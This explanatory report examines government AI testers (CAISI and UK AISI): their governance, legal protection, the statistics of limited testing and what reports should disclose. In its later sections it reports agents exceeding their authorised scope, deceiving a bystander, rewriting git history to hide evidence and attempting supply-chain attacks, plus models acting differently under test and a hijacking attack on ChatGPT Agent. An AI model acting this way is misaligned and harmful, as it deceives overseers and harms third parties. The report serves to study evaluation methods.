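Critics worry that political appointees could change or suppress CAISI's findings to please the technology industry. Caroline Siegel Singh of the Federation of American Scientists told the Associated Press that she hoped nonpartisan or bipartisan experts would set policy. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice, a legal think tank, objects to treating model safety mainly as a national security matter. He thinks this encourages secrecy and pushes aside consumer protection, privacy and civil rights.

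There is no public evidence that anyone has altered a CAISI finding, but this is only weak reassurance because the centre publishes so few findings. If CAISI found a serious weakness in a popular model and the White House decided that a warning would be bad for business, the public would probably not learn of the weakness or the decision under the present arrangement.

The actions of Cairncross's office give critics a stronger argument than the reporting line alone. He helped impose the halt on publication, his office refused to produce the framework documents, and Politico traced the request to withhold new models from UK AISI to his office. If he also supervises CAISI's senior staff, his office will have a large say in what the centre tests and what others can learn about the results.

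The argument about pleasing industry is less convincing, since OpenAI has lobbied for CAISI to have more resources and responsibilities. But this lobbying doesn't prove that CAISI is independent, because OpenAI could prefer a familiar civilian tester to the NSA. Analysts cited by Hindustan Times say developers may fear delays if security officials judge their models risky.

Supporters of the new arrangement say that officials closer to the president will have more prominence and perhaps more money. Transformer's account of the summer shows why prominence matters. CAISI seems to have tested Anthropic's model days before the government forced it offline in June, and Fall reportedly received a briefing on what the model could do. But the decision resulted from a contest between presidential advisers and business leaders, and CAISI's evaluations seem to have had little influence on it. CAISI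 also had only a minor role in delaying and then approving GPT-5.6.

Good tests are of limited use if nobody consults the results, and a CAISI official who works near Kratsios might get them to the right people in time. Kratsios has also said publicly that the centre needs more resources, so his supervision could help it grow, although the extra money had not arrived by late November.

A second argument for the change is that security agencies have information that civilian testers lack. The NSA may know which software flaws a hostile state is looking for, and CAISI could test whether a model helps find them. But CAISI could already borrow cleared specialists through the TRAINS taskforce, and its May agreements covered testing in classified environments. Access to classified information therefore doesn't require CAISI's leaders to work for the White House or CAISI to stay silent about unclassified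 tests.

*Keep the Mission, Expand the Resources* (2026), published in City Journal, a free-market think tank's magazine, argues that CAISI is right to focus on security but has too little capacity. Federal News Network's *AI safety depends on government capacity. Washington is weakening it* (2026) is much more critical of the administration, but it agrees that capacity is too low and calls on the government to rebuild its expertise.

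Present evidence supports the critics on publication, but also the defenders' claim that CAISI lacked influence before the change. It is not yet clear whether the new reporting line will reduce the centre's independence or increase its resources. The administration could answer much of the criticism by letting CAISI publish its unclassified results, without changing the reporting line again.

### The British comparison

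Britain also dropped "safety" from its institute's name, four months before the United States did. Ministers said the AI Security Institute would concentrate on risks such as weapons development, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. The institute's May 2025 research agenda still included human influence and societal resilience, so its mission narrowed less than the ministers' list suggests.

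The change did not reduce the institute's capacity. Its technical team more than tripled between May 2024 and the spring of 2026, and it kept publishing detailed results. It has also survived the abolition of its parent department and two changes of prime minister, from Rishi Sunak to Keir Starmer and then to Andy Burnham.

The UK AI Security Institute also had leadership changes. A former chief AI officer at GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, became interim director in September 2025, according to Transformer, and Henry de Zoete held the post a year later. Geoffrey Irving, the institute's chief scientist, has left. A team of more than 100 can cope with such departures better than one of a few dozen, because more people know how each test works.

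British experience also suggests that a tester can work close to the head of government and still report problems publicly. UK AISI is now part of the Office for the Prime Minister and Cabinet, a new department, and its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, also advises the prime minister on AI. After the move in July 2026, the institute publicly disclosed unauthorised actions by its agents, which embarrassed both the institute and the developers.

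The institute has not yet faced a hostile British government. All three prime ministers have supported it, and none has had a public feud with a leading developer. It has no founding statute, so a hostile prime minister could order it to stop publishing or move its staff to other work. Its size and reputation would make that politically awkward, which gives it some protection, but less than a legal duty would.

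### Protection in law

CAISI is also not established by statute. H.R. 9363, the AI Security and Innovation Act, would write the centre and its responsibilities into law. Transformer argues that this would help protect CAISI from political influence and make it harder for a hostile administration to abolish. The added stability might also attract staff, who would have less reason to fear that the office would close within a year.

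The clearest benefit of establishing a centre by statute would be protection against abolition. A president can revoke an executive order in a day, and a commerce secretary can reorganise an office that Congress never created, but closing a statutory centre would normally require another act of Congress. Duties written into the law would also give Congress and the courts a standard for judging the administration.

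Legal status alone would have done much less to prevent the events of 2026. NIST has had a basis in law since 1901, but the White House still halted the publications of one of its centres. A statute does not by itself guarantee funding or prevent a president from removing a director, leaving the post vacant or encouraging specialists to resign.

Different clauses would protect different parts of CAISI's capacity:

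| What needs protection | A clause that could help | Remaining weakness |
|---|---|---|
| People | A deadline for appointing a director, and a minimum number of technical staff | Specialists can still resign |
| Agreements with developers | A duty to maintain a testing programme | Developers can still refuse access |
| Test suites | A duty to update tests for named risks every year | Officials could make only token updates |
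| Publication | A public summary of each assessment by a fixed date, with secret details in an annex for Congress | Officials could classify too much |

The publication clause would probably give the most protection for the least money. CAISI already writes up its tests, so a summary would cost little. Congress could allow a delay of several months before publication to give developers time to fix weaknesses. If officials classified nearly everything, members of Congress who had read the annexes could at least challenge that decision. A minimum staff number would be harder to enforce, because too few specialists, such as virologists, might apply.

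The bill also requires a study of whether CAISI should leave NIST and whether it needs more powers. Some lawmakers have considered moving it to the departments of Energy, War or State, because the Commerce Department's job of promoting growth can conflict with safety. The Energy Department is a plausible choice because it has security expertise and a supercomputing agreement with AI companies.

A move would also have drawbacks. Staff might need new clearances and computer systems, developers might have to renegotiate their agreements, and some specialists might take the opportunity to leave. For a year or more, these problems could outweigh a modest gain in authority, because the centre has only a few dozen people. Congress could reduce the risk by keeping the existing team at NIST until the new office was ready to take over its tests.

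## What a limited test can and cannot establish

A week of testing on a modest token budget can prove that a model has a dangerous ability, but it can rarely prove that the model lacks one. People use test results to support five claims: that a model can do something, that it cannot, that it does something at a given rate, that it is more capable than another model, and that it is safe to release.

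### The evidence each claim needs

In the next table, X is a specific task, such as taking over a particular simulated network.

| Claim | Evidence it needs | Common weaknesses |
|---|---|---|
| The model can do X | One success that testers have verified | Cheating, a faulty test, or a loose description of X |
| The model cannot do X | Failures despite elicitation and budgets that match what an attacker could manage | Poor prompts, small budgets, limited access |
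| The model does X at a given rate | Many independent runs under stated conditions | Few runs, or conditions unlike real use |
| The model is more capable than another | The same tasks and limits, similar elicitation, and a gap too large to blame on chance | Uneven effort, few runs |
| The model is safe to release | Evidence about abilities, behaviour and safeguards, plus a judgement about acceptable risk | Untested dangers, later changes |

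A short test can provide strong evidence that a model has an ability. UK AISI tested a pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra on Zero Energy, its hardest cyber range, from 10 to 13 November 2026, according to Diario TI's *GPT-6.2 Astra supera la prueba de ciberataque más difícil del Reino Unido*. The range simulates the network of a company doing sensitive research and, unlike The Last Ones, has no deliberately planted way in. The model succeeded in all 12 attempts, though one success would have shown that it could take over this network.

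The network's setup limits how far that result extends. According to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), a misconfigured router let the models reach internal services without first breaking into the outer machines. The range also had no security team, and one of Windows' main password protections was off. The test therefore shows that GPT-6.2 Astra can take over Zero Energy as configured, but not that it can break into a well-defended company. Peter Haigh of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) made the same point, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*.

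Failures are harder to interpret. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt at Zero Energy, but UK AISI cautioned that better scaffolding, a larger budget or a human guide could improve any of the results. In September, Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reported that the model's observed abilities did not extend to successful attacks on fully hardened targets. Within three months, UK AISI found that Astra solved Zero Energy in all 11 completed runs. The two results don't conflict, because the targets were different, but the second shows that Irregular's finding did not support the broader claim that Astra cannot break into hardened networks.

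A time limit can also stop runs that would have succeeded. GPT-6 Astra's median run on Zero Energy took 42.6 hours, so with a 24-hour limit the institute would have recorded at least half of the successes as failures.

### What a run of failures rules out

Suppose that a model has the same chance of success, p, in every run and that the runs are independent. The chance that it fails all n runs is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest success rate that is still reasonably consistent with n failures, set that chance to 5% and solve for p:

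(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

| Runs, all failures | Highest success rate consistent with the result |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 60 | 5% |
| 300 | 1% |

For large n, the limit is roughly 3 ÷ n, so lowering it tenfold takes ten times as many runs, which gets expensive for long tasks. At GPT-6 Astra's median cost of $429 a run, 300 runs of Zero Energy would cost about $129,000, nearly a fifth of what CAISI might have for computing in a year.

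Even a 1% success rate can be dangerous. An attacker who makes 100 attempts has a 63% chance (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰) of succeeding at least once. This matters most when failed attempts have no consequences for the attacker, as when a model searches a private copy of some software for flaws, and less when the first failure would alert the victim.

The limit also applies only to what the testers ran. If a model fails 60 times on one simulated network, the testers learn little about how it would do on a different one. If they instead run it once on each of 60 different networks and it fails every time, they can put an upper limit on its average success rate across networks of that kind, but it might still succeed often on a few of them.

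### Rates and comparisons

Ten attempts give only a rough success rate. GPT-5.5 completed The Last Ones in three of ten attempts, which is consistent with a true rate of about 7% to 65%. If the true rate were 7%, three or more successes would occur only about 2.5% of the time, and if it were 65%, three or fewer would be about as unlikely. Claude Mythos Preview's six successes in ten are consistent with a true rate of 26% to 88%.

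These ranges overlap so much that the result is weak evidence that Mythos Preview is better at this task. If both models had the same true success rate and nine of their 20 combined attempts succeeded, a gap of three or more successes would arise by chance about 37% of the time. The institute would need about 40 attempts with each model to have an 80% chance of detecting a real difference between success rates of 30% and 60%. The institute itself advises against treating any single benchmark result as a precise measure of capability, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* (2026).

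Large gaps between models take far fewer runs to detect. If one model succeeded in all four of its attempts and another failed in all four, chance alone would produce such a split only one time in 35. GPT-6.2 Astra is therefore almost certainly better at Zero Energy than GPT-5.6 Sol, as long as both had similar tools and budgets.

UK AISI also compared how often three OpenAI models carried out attacks nobody had asked for. Another language model simulated the whole scenario, so no real systems were involved, according to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026). The models were meant to complete a cyber exercise, but in 29.2% of runs GPT-6 Astra instead completed a supply-chain attack, which plants malicious code in software that others use. The rate was 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol and zero for GPT-5.5, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6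 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026).

If each model had the same number of runs, the smallest number that gives both percentages is 48, with 14 attacks by Astra and three by Sol. If the institute ran 48 per model, chance would rarely produce the gap between Astra and Sol, but it could easily produce the gap between Sol and GPT-5.5. GPT-5.5's result of zero attacks would still be consistent with a true rate of up to 6%.

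### Why more runs don't fix weak elicitation

Extra runs reduce the error that comes from chance. They don't reduce the error that comes from testing the model badly. Suppose that a model solves a task 40% of the time with the right tools but only 1% of the time with the tester's standard prompt. The average squared error in the tester's estimate of the model's best performance is:

(0.40 − 0.01)² + (0.01 × 0.99) ÷ n

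The first term comes from weak elicitation and doesn't contain n, so adding runs doesn't reduce it. With 1,000 runs instead of ten, the tester would have a very precise estimate of the model's performance under weak elicitation, but the typical error (the square root of this sum) would fall only from 39.1 percentage points to 39.0.

Trying different set-ups helps much more. Suppose that one in five plausible set-ups would bring out the ability, with a 40% success rate, and that the others never would. A tester who uses all 60 runs on a single set-up has about a 20% chance of seeing any success. One who tries ten set-ups with six runs each has an 88% chance. The estimated success rate for each set-up is less precise, but this matters little if the aim is to find out whether the ability exists.

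According to OpenAI, CAISI's experts found two new vulnerabilities in 2025 in ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that operates a computer for its user. They at first thought attackers couldn't exploit the flaws, but then combined them with a hijacking attack on the agent itself, and the combination worked about half the time. If they had only repeated their original attempts, they would have become more confident in the false conclusion that the flaws couldn't be exploited.

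### UK AISI's 122 runs

The incident that UK AISI reported in August 2026 is very good evidence for some claims and poor evidence for others. The institute had run one cyber challenge 122 times with seven models, and agents took unauthorised actions in ten of the runs. AISI's *Incident Report* gives enough detail to calculate the share of each model's runs that were affected.

| Model | Runs | Runs with unauthorised actions | Share |
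|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 21% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 3% |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0% |
| All | 122 | 10 | 8% |

The evidence is strongest for the claim that a model can start deceiving real people without being told to. *Claude Mythos 5 Tried to Backdoor a Real Open-Source Project in Testing* (The Hacker News, 2026) reports that a Mythos 5 agent tried for 34 hours to plant malicious code in an open-source project. When a bystander warned that the code was malicious, the agent denied it, rewrote the project branch's history to hide the evidence, and used a second account to vouch for its work. GitHub, which hosts the project, confirmed that some of the agents' actions broke its rules.

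The attack failed, so the runs did not show that the agent could complete one. The agent's plan was based on a mistake, because the project was unrelated to the test. The runs also provide little evidence about the models' public versions, which keep their cyber classifiers on.

The 8% rate is much weaker evidence. If the runs had been independent, ten affected runs in 122 would be consistent with a true rate of about 4% to 15%. But one agent left accounts and instructions on GitHub that later agents found and used, so the runs were not independent. In several runs, a faulty prompt also led the agent to believe it couldn't solve the task without going beyond its intended scope.

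The same problems affect the comparison between Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. If the runs were independent and both models had the same true rate, Mythos 5 would account for at least nine of the ten affected runs only about 2% of the time. This suggests a real difference, but The Hacker News points out that nobody has established that the two models were tested under matching conditions, and AISI did not present the figures as a comparison.

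Anthropic later ran a fairer comparison by starting several models from the same point in the Mythos 5 transcript. Kumari reports in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* that Mythos 5 began the GitHub attack in 83% of these replays, while three other models did so in 0% to 13%. This is good evidence that Mythos 5 was more likely than the other three to attack in that situation. But 83% is a poor estimate of how often it would attack in general, because the replays began shortly before a known attack. The 21% and 83% figures can both be accurate because they describe different conditions.

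### From "no serious danger found" to "acceptable to release"

A developer or minister might argue that state testers found no serious danger in a model, so releasing it is acceptable. The argument depends on five premises:

1. The testers' elicitation brought out roughly what a realistic attacker could get from the model.
2. Their tasks covered the serious dangers.
3. The version they tested is the version the developer will release.
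4. The model behaves in use as it did under test.
5. Nobody will make the model much more dangerous after its release.

If each premise had a 90% chance of being true, independently of the others, all five would hold only 59% of the time.

**Adequate elicitation.** UK AISI wrote after its first year that it had a long way to go before it could claim to get close to a model's best performance. It still describes the Zero Energy results as a minimum, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. But testers only need to find what a realistic attacker could get from the model, not the model's limit. A week of testing may be enough to match what a beginner could get with an ordinary account, but it is unlikely to match what a hostile state could get in months.

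In the 122 runs, UK AISI was measuring hacking skill, not looking for deception. Its security team noticed the problem only because data was leaving a test system through Tor, an anonymity network. If staff had checked only whether the agents solved the challenge, they could have missed the most important finding. The institute used lessons from such incidents to design its simulated test of GPT-6 Astra, but it says how to find failures that no earlier model has shown is an "urgent and open technical question".

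Developers keep changing models until launch, so the tested version may differ from the released one. The premise that the two are the same is the easiest to check, because the developer knows whether it is true and can tell the testers.

A test may not show how a model behaves outside it. A model that recognises a test might behave better than usual to avoid being caught, or worse because it thinks nobody can get hurt. UK AISI considers this the main limitation of its Astra simulations. The evidence from Mythos 5 is mixed. One agent reasoned that GitHub was "genuinely real" but apparently still decided that the developers it targeted were part of the exercise, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*.

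UK AISI later repeated the scenario and told the model that its target was a real person with no connection to the test. The attack rate did not fall, according to The Indian Express' *UK's AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people*. When researchers asked whether the attack would cause harm, the model often agreed that it would, then attacked anyway. These experiments make it harder to dismiss the July behaviour as a harmless response to an obvious test. They also show that testers need to observe how a model behaves rather than rely on asking it what it would do.

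Relying on an earlier clean result assumes that the model has not improved since the test. This is usually false for a popular model, because developers keep updating it and outsiders build better tools for it. According to the AI Security Institute, a longer context window (the amount of text the model can consider at once) or a service that lets customers fine-tune the model could also justify a new test. A clean result should therefore come with an expiry date or a list of changes that would trigger a new test.

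Even if all five premises were true, the conclusion would still require a judgement about how much risk is acceptable. Finding a dangerous ability doesn't by itself rule out release. OpenAI concluded that GPT-6 Astra had reached its "critical" level of cyber capability, then set out the safeguards needed against malicious users and unauthorised actions by the model. Whether releasing the model was acceptable depends largely on how well those safeguards work. UK AISI has said that the science is too immature for independent tests to certify a model as safe.

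A clean test does support the weaker conclusion that the danger is less likely than it seemed before. Suppose experts put the chance that a model has a dangerous ability at 20%, and the test never raises a false alarm. The table shows the chance that remains after the test finds nothing.

| Chance that the test finds the ability if it exists | Chance of the ability after a clean result |
|---|---|
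| 30% | 15% |
| 65% | 8% |
| 90% | 2% |

The figures are invented, but they show why "no serious danger found" means little without some account of how hard the testers looked.

### Strong findings from limited tests

The findings of short government tests suggest that such tests are useful despite their limits. The four-day test of GPT-6.2 Astra proved that the model had an ability UK AISI had not expected from any public model in 2026. At the median cost of $168 a run, the 12 runs would have cost about $2,000. The result led the NCSC to advise organisations to treat any cyber risk analysis from 2025 or earlier as out of date, and to fix weaknesses in systems exposed to the internet within hours.

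CAISI's attack on ChatGPT Agent gave OpenAI specific flaws to fix. OpenAI says one benefit of working with the two governments' testers is rapid feedback that helps it fix such flaws. The 122 runs led UK AISI to tighten its own security. They also helped shape the simulated test that found similar behaviour in GPT-6 Astra before the model's public release.

Each finding required only one verified problem, which a small team can realistically aim for. Preparation also made the short tests more productive. UK AISI had spent five months building Zero Energy with the American security company SpecterOps, so it could use nearly all of the four days to run the model.

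These cases show that limited tests can produce strong findings, but they can't show how often such tests miss a serious danger, because the public hears only about the problems that testers find.

### Credibility and depth

The depth of a test is how thoroughly the testers looked, and its credibility is how much reason outsiders have to believe the results. If a developer spent three months testing its own model and published one reassuring sentence, the test would be deep but have little credibility. If a government team spent three days on a few cyber tasks and published its methods, results and mistakes, its conclusions would be narrow but credible.

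Credibility depends mainly on four things: independence, published methods, stated limits and repeatability.

Independence means that the people who judge the results don't gain from a particular answer. It also helps if one group sets the standard and another applies it. The Federation of American Scientists proposes that federally funded research centres assess the NSA's classified standards for frontier models. These centres don't depend on developers for money and already have secure facilities. The extra review would take time, but it would give someone outside the NSA a chance to catch its errors.

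Published methods let outsiders check whether a test measures what the tester claims. UK AISI describes some of its methods in separate technical reports, such as *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026). Publishing the tasks would be riskier, because developers could train models on them and some contain dangerous information. A tester can publish the method and a few harmless examples, then let a trusted second body inspect the rest. CAISI can't build much public credibility this way while the administration prevents it from publishing its assessments.

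If a report doesn't state a test's limits, readers will assume the test covered more than it did. UK AISI made the rest of its report more believable by disclosing the router mistake in Zero Energy, even though doing so made the result less impressive and its own review had missed the mistake.

A test is repeatable if another team, or the same team later, could run it again and get a similar result. UK AISI and Anthropic each ran their own experiments to investigate the Mythos 5 incident, and both found that the model tended to attack. This is more convincing than one investigation would be, although Anthropic was studying its own product. Exact repetition isn't always possible. UK AISI has had tighter internet controls since October 2026, so a new run of the July challenge could produce fewer attacks simply because the agents have fewer opportunities.

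A small tester can often improve its credibility more easily than the depth of its testing. Describing a test's limits takes a few days of writing, while a second round of red-teaming requires scarce specialists and more time with the model.

### What a test report should disclose

A reader needs to know the time, access and token budget behind a result to judge what it supports.

| Subject | What to disclose | Why it matters |
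|---|---|---|
| Time | Dates of first working access and final results; days lost to faults; longest run allowed | Shows whether staff had time to improve their prompts and whether long tasks could finish |
| Model version | The version tested and any known differences from the released one | Shows whether the result applies to the product |
| Access | Safeguards on or off; access to full reasoning, fine-tuning and the internet; requests the developer refused | Helps readers tell a lack of ability from a refusal or a missing tool |
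| Token budget | Limit per attempt, typical use, and whether performance was still rising at the limit | Shows whether a failure might become a success with more computing |
| Runs | Number planned, completed, stopped early and excluded | Lets readers calculate the uncertainty and spot selective reporting |
| Checks | How staff verified successes and looked for cheating | Shows whether a claimed ability is real |
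| Coverage | Risk areas tested, tested lightly and left out | Prevents a clean cyber result from passing as a clean result overall |

The number of unfinished runs is easy to overlook. GPT-6 Astra solved Zero Energy in all 11 runs it completed. If another run had stopped because the model ran out of tokens, it should count as a failure at that budget, but it could reasonably be left out if a server failure had stopped it.

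Anthropic has published some of this information for METR's investigation of the company's cyber incidents. The first agreement runs for eight weeks, and both sides can agree to extend it. METR can read transcripts from outside the period of the incidents, and Anthropic's employees may share confidential information with it. Readers can use these terms to judge the eventual findings and whether METR had enough time.

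Developers may object that disclosure would reveal trade secrets, and governments may worry about telling attackers which dangers they haven't tested. These are good reasons to withhold exact prompts, dangerous tasks and details of a model's design, but weaker reasons to withhold the number of days, the token limit or the number of runs, which would help an attacker very little. If a risk area is too sensitive to name, the tester could publish the figures and give the full list of risk areas to a parliamentary or congressional committee.
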